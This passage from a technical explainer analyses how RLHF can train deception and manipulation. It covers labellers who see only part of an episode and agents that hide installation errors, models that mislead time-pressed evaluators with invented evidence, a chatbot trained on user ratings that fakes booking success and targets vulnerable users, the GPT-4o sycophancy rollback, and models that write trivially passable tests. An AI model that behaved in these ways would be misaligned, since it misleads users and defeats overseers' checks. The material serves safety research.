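| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WARM | 1.00 | above 0.9 |

InfoRM and RRM reduced the bias, but the responses also improved much less. This trade-off was hard to avoid in the experiment because the starting model had learned to write good answers mainly in their biased form. It might not occur with a model that could also write good unbiased answers.

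Iterative RLHF produced a similar result. Hahm and colleagues added new comparisons from the best policy of each round, retrained the reward model on all the data, and restarted policy training from the initial model. The bias rate rose quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth, though the win rate also improved more slowly in that round.

By the fifth round, both responses were biased in 64.5 per cent of preference pairs, up from 3.1 per cent in the first. Features shared by both responses cancel out, so these pairs diluted the evidence in favour of the word without providing any against it. An unbiased response beat a biased one in at most 0.12 per cent of pairs in any round. Labelling more of the policy's own responses can't fill this gap, because the policy rarely writes the good unbiased answers that labellers would need to see.

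FPO would probably not help either. It penalises responses that the reward model rates more highly than the labels justify, but here people do prefer the biased responses to the alternatives they are shown.

To detect tampering, Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts on which the model's responses fall into two groups, one with high rewards and one with low. They sampled 512 responses to each of 200 prompts and tested whether the model's internal representations separated in this way. The test flagged 50 prompts for the tampering model and two for an ordinary one, and "can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts. But 56 per cent of the flagged prompts did not contain the phrase, and the test missed 44 per cent of the prompts that did. Good and bad answers can form separate groups without any hidden bias, so the method is better suited to choosing prompts to inspect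 than to showing that tampering has occurred.

A more direct remedy would be to add responses that the policy didn't write. Good answers without the suspect feature, from people or an unrelated model, would give labellers the missing comparison. The developer would first have to suspect the right feature, which is easier for a repeated word or a brand name than for a political slant. Labellers would also have to recognise the better answer.

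## When the model can influence the judge

In the previous section, the policy influenced which answers people compared, and so what the reward model learned in retraining, but people's standards and beliefs stayed the same. A model can change those too. A chatbot that praises every draft may lower a writer's standards, and an assistant that reports a failed booking as a success may get a good rating because the user believes the report.

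### Adding the person to the state

The token-level MDP has a fixed reward function, and its state contains only text. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five components:

- S, the states of the outside world, such as the conversation so far.

- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

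- A, the actions.

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.

- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

An action can therefore change how the person judges later actions. Each reward function can evaluate any action, whatever the person's cognitive state when the action is taken. This matters because people can object now to something they would enjoy after being manipulated into wanting it.

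Suppose a writer shows a chatbot a draft on each of two evenings. The chatbot can criticise the draft carefully, praise it or say nothing. The writer starts out demanding. Praise makes them permanently approval-seeking, while criticism and silence don't change their standards. The table gives the reward for one evening.

| Writer's standards | Criticism | Praise | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 2 | −3 | 0 |
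| Approval-seeking | −6 | 8 | 0 |

Criticising twice earns 2 + 2 = 4. Praising twice earns −3 + 8 = 5, because the writer dislikes the first round of praise but loves the second. No other plan earns more than 2. The model therefore earns more reward by changing the writer's standards than by meeting them, even though every rating is sincere.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions, transitions are deterministic, and the change from one reward function to the other cannot be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon. In this example the averages are 8 and 2, and a horizon of two evenings is long enough.

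### Whose standards count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in which of the person's reward functions they use to evaluate each turn. Some refer to how the person would have changed without the AI system. In the example, the writer would have stayed demanding.

| Objective | Standards that evaluate each turn | Best plan in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The writer's standards at that moment | Praise twice |
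| Final reward | The writer's standards at the end | Praise twice |
| Initial reward | The writer's standards at the start | Criticise twice |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the writer would have had without the chatbot | Criticise twice |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current standards, but the policy must not alter how they develop | Criticise twice |
| Myopic reward | Current standards, counting only the present turn | Criticise twice |
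| Privileged reward | One set of standards that the developer selects | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | All possible standards, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Say nothing |

Final reward favours praise even more strongly than real-time reward does. Looking back, an approval-seeking writer gives two evenings of praise a reward of 16, while a writer who is still demanding gives two evenings of criticism a reward of 4.

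Criticism is the best action here under four objectives, but each has problems in other cases. Initial reward can lock in a person's initial standards, so a writer who already sought approval would get only praise. It can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves this initial ambition helps him become a poet, and he then wishes he weren't one. Natural-shifts reward leads to the same outcome in that case. The constrained objective rules out even a good teacher who raises a student's standards, and myopic reward ignores long-term harm.

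ParetoUD looks for a policy that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. It rejects any such policy if another is better for one version and no worse for the rest. In the example, praise harms the demanding writer and criticism harms the approval-seeking one. No mixture of the two satisfies both, so the only acceptable policy is silence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

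Even if θ is added to the state of an ordinary MDP, the developer must still decide which θ supplies the reward. Using the current θ gives real-time reward, which favours praise. Once the developer has decided how to score a complete history, an ordinary MDP can represent that decision.

Two of the paper's examples have identical mathematics. In one, an AI system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants to see conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired Diana into exercising, and once energised she wants the nudges. Many people would object to the first and welcome the second. The mathematics can't distinguish them, so the developer needs a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

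### Changed preferences and mistaken judgements

A user who wrongly believes that a booking succeeded would change their rating after learning the facts, but the approval-seeking writer may know all the facts and still want praise. A developer can correct a mistaken rating by finding out what the person would have said with full information, but has no equally neutral standard for correcting a changed preference.

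The DR-MDP combines beliefs and preferences in θ because ratings reflect both. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone should not generally count as a change in the reward function, but they expect the two kinds of change to be hard to separate in practice. For example, praise might convince a writer that a draft is good and also make them care less about its quality.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies only the labeller's mistakes. It assumes that the labeller has a fixed reward function and no changing moods, but sees only part of what happened.

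### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Let τ be the full sequence of states in an episode, G(τ) its return (the true total reward), and O(τ) what the labeller observes. From an observation o, the labeller forms a belief B(τ′|o) about which sequence τ′ produced it. The labeller then compares two episodes by their expected returns under these beliefs and chooses between them with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

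Ordinary RLHF treats these labels as if the labeller had seen everything. If each sequence always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns, up to a constant,

G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′).

This is how good the episode looks to the labeller. Write J(π) for a policy's average true return and J_obs(π) for its average apparent return. RLHF then favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The labeller's errors are

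overestimation: E⁺(τ) = max( 0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ) ),

underestimation: E⁻(τ) = max( 0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ) ).

With a bar for the average over a policy's episodes, Lang and colleagues define two failures of a policy π relative to a comparison policy π₀:

- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π₀) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π₀). The policy looks better, and the labeller overestimates it more.

- Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π₀) and J(π) < J(π₀). The labeller underestimates the policy less, but its true return is lower.

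Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever partial observation leads RLHF to a worse policy. More exactly, let π* maximise J but not J_obs, and let π_obs maximise J_obs but not J. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*. The proof follows from the identity

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

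Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

Suppose an agent can try to install software, and the labeller sees only a log. This follows the paper's examples but uses simpler numbers. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure shown in the log is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6, and no attempt is worth 0. Installation works half the time, so trying is worth 1 on average if the agent reports errors and 0 if it hides them. The agent should therefore report them.

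A hidden failure leaves the log blank. If the labeller thinks a blank log has a one-third chance of meaning a hidden failure and otherwise means no attempt, they value it at −2. Hiding errors then appears worth (6 − 2)/2 = 2, and RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Average overestimation rises from 0 to 2, which is deceptive inflation. Reporting errors looks better only if the labeller thinks a blank log has more than a two-thirds chance of meaning a hidden failure.

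A labeller's suspicion can also cause overjustification. Suppose instead that installation always works. A quiet success leaves a blank log and is worth 6, while a success with a long log is worth 5 because someone has to read it. If the labeller thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, which is worth 0, they value a quiet success at only 3. RLHF then teaches the agent to write the long log, which lowers the true return from 6 to 5.

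### Recovering the true return

A developer who knew exactly what labellers believe could include those beliefs when fitting the reward. The labels would then determine the expected return for each observation, up to a constant. However, two return functions can still fit all the labels if their difference, D, has two properties:

- D averages to zero under the labeller's belief for every possible observation.

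- D is itself the total of some set of rewards for individual states.

The labels determine the true return up to a constant exactly when the only such D is zero. Lang and colleagues write this condition as ker **B** ∩ im Γ = {0}, where the matrix **B** converts returns into expected returns given each observation, and Γ converts state rewards into returns.

The condition fails in their version of the installation task with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the labeller considers both cases equally likely. A return of 6 in both cases then produces the same labels as a return of 100 with suppression and −88 without it. A reward model that learned the second pair would strongly favour suppression. Unlike potential-based shaping, this ambiguity can therefore change the best policy.

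Lang and colleagues tested four small simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all of them, while a version that used the labeller's true beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, since the labels did not determine the return. They also prove that when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

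This doesn't yet give a practical method, because people don't form beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a complex task. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what labellers expect about a few relevant features, or letting labellers question the model about what they couldn't see. The second approach depends on the model answering honestly.

### Evaluators with too little time

A labeller can see everything and still miss much of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They asked people to judge the answers from before and after training.

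For question answering, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers after seeing the model's choice and its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The table shows how the judgements changed after RLHF. The share of correct answers barely rose in any setting.

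| Task and training reward | Approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | +18.3 points |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. After training, the model invented or selectively quoted evidence and wrote consistent arguments for false answers, although Wen and colleagues had not told it to mislead anyone. This fits the description of deceptive inflation, except that the evaluators were limited by a lack of time rather than a hidden log.

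The programming result is less surprising, because a model trained to pass simple tests will get past people who rely on them. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, a rule meant to imitate evaluators who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The evaluators in both tasks were hurried, and more time might have reduced the effect.

Standard detection methods may not help. Wen and colleagues tested a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had detected a deliberately planted backdoor almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

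### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, replaced paid labellers with simulated users. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to users played by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on these ratings with KTO and repeated the process. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well at the start, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds, it learned the behaviours in the table.

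| Setting | Turns | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 1 | Encouraging harmful plans, such as drug use |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with extreme views |
| Booking a trip | 2 | Claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, or discouraging the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | 2 | Leaving out the dangers, so that the user was more likely to go ahead |

The mechanisms differ between tasks. In the booking task, users couldn't see the failed tool call, so they based their ratings on a false belief. In the single-turn settings, users already wanted agreement, and the model learned to agree with them. Only the advice task resembles the writer example, because there the model influenced a choice that affected the user's later ratings. Its simulated users had a good experience after making the harmful choice, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is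 unrealistic.

In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested a mixed population of users. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it mainly to them, while behaving normally with everyone else. This behaviour resembles a backdoor triggered by signs of vulnerability, although no attacker planted it. These simulated users were easy to recognise because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users may give fainter clues, but a deployed model may also have longer histories to draw on.

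Adding safety data during training reduced the harm only slightly but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Filtering out bad conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

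### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

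OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account includes no test that isolates the effect of the ratings. The account establishes that user ratings entered the training reward of a deployed model that became sycophantic, and makes it plausible that they contributed. It gives no evidence that users' preferences changed, that the model singled out vulnerable people or that anyone manipulated the ratings.

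The failure of the checks is easier to establish. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user signals were positive. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had added to training. If users rate agreeable answers more highly than they deserve, a check based on those ratings will tend to miss the problem.

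### Why the horizon matters

If training counted only one evening at a time, the chatbot in the writer example would choose criticism, which gets a reward of 2, over praise, which gets −3. Praise gets more reward overall only because the writer's standards have changed by the second evening, and single-turn training gives the first reply no credit for that change.

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later evenings less weight. Over two evenings, praise is better when −3 + 8γ exceeds 2 + 2γ, which requires γ above about 0.83. If the evenings continued forever, γ would only have to exceed about 0.45. Training on long-run returns therefore strengthens the policy's incentive to change the user, and longer episodes also allow influence that takes several steps.

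A short horizon doesn't help when a single reply can influence its own rating. Labellers judge a response after reading it, so it may already have changed their beliefs or standards. If the writer became approval-seeking before rating the first evening, praise would earn 8 and criticism 2. This is why Carroll and colleagues can compare ordinary RLHF to both myopic reward, since it trains on single responses, and final reward, since the labeller judges them afterwards.

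A short horizon can also leave out the harmful effects of influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets more reward today but makes users distrust later recommendations. A recommender that counts only today's reward chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This could discourage flattery that users come to resent, but it could also reward flattery that makes users dependent, since an approval-seeking user may stay satisfied for a long time.

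### Short-horizon optimisation and its cost

Looking only one step ahead makes a policy less capable, because many useful actions pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep long-term planning without training on long-term outcomes. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, chooses each action to maximise

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to, so a strategy gets no credit for succeeding in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

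Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning does create that incentive. Farquhar and colleagues consider long tasks harder to oversee partly because an agent with tools may also be able to tamper with the automated systems that grade it.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, so its measured reward was high but its programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better performance on the separate tests. MONA also avoided the multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced in two other experiments, a loan-review task with a language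 model and a simple grid world. None of the three experiments involved a person whose preferences could change.

In the writer example, MONA's effect depends heavily on the overseer. If the overseer wants the writer to keep their demanding standards, praise gets no approval bonus and criticism has the higher total. If the overseer instead estimates future prospects by predicting the writer's ratings, praise gets a bonus of 6 because it raises the next evening's expected reward from 2 to 8. Its total becomes 3, compared with 2 for criticism, so the policy again has an incentive to change the writer. MONA prevents the policy from finding this strategy on its own, but the overseer still has to decide whose standards to apply.

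MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to win undeserved approval within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy in individual responses, so it would not have removed the incentive behind the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues found, or behind the single-turn encouragement of harmful plans in the therapy setting.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that expert players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have discouraged the move. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited. They proposed it as preparation for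 much more capable ones.
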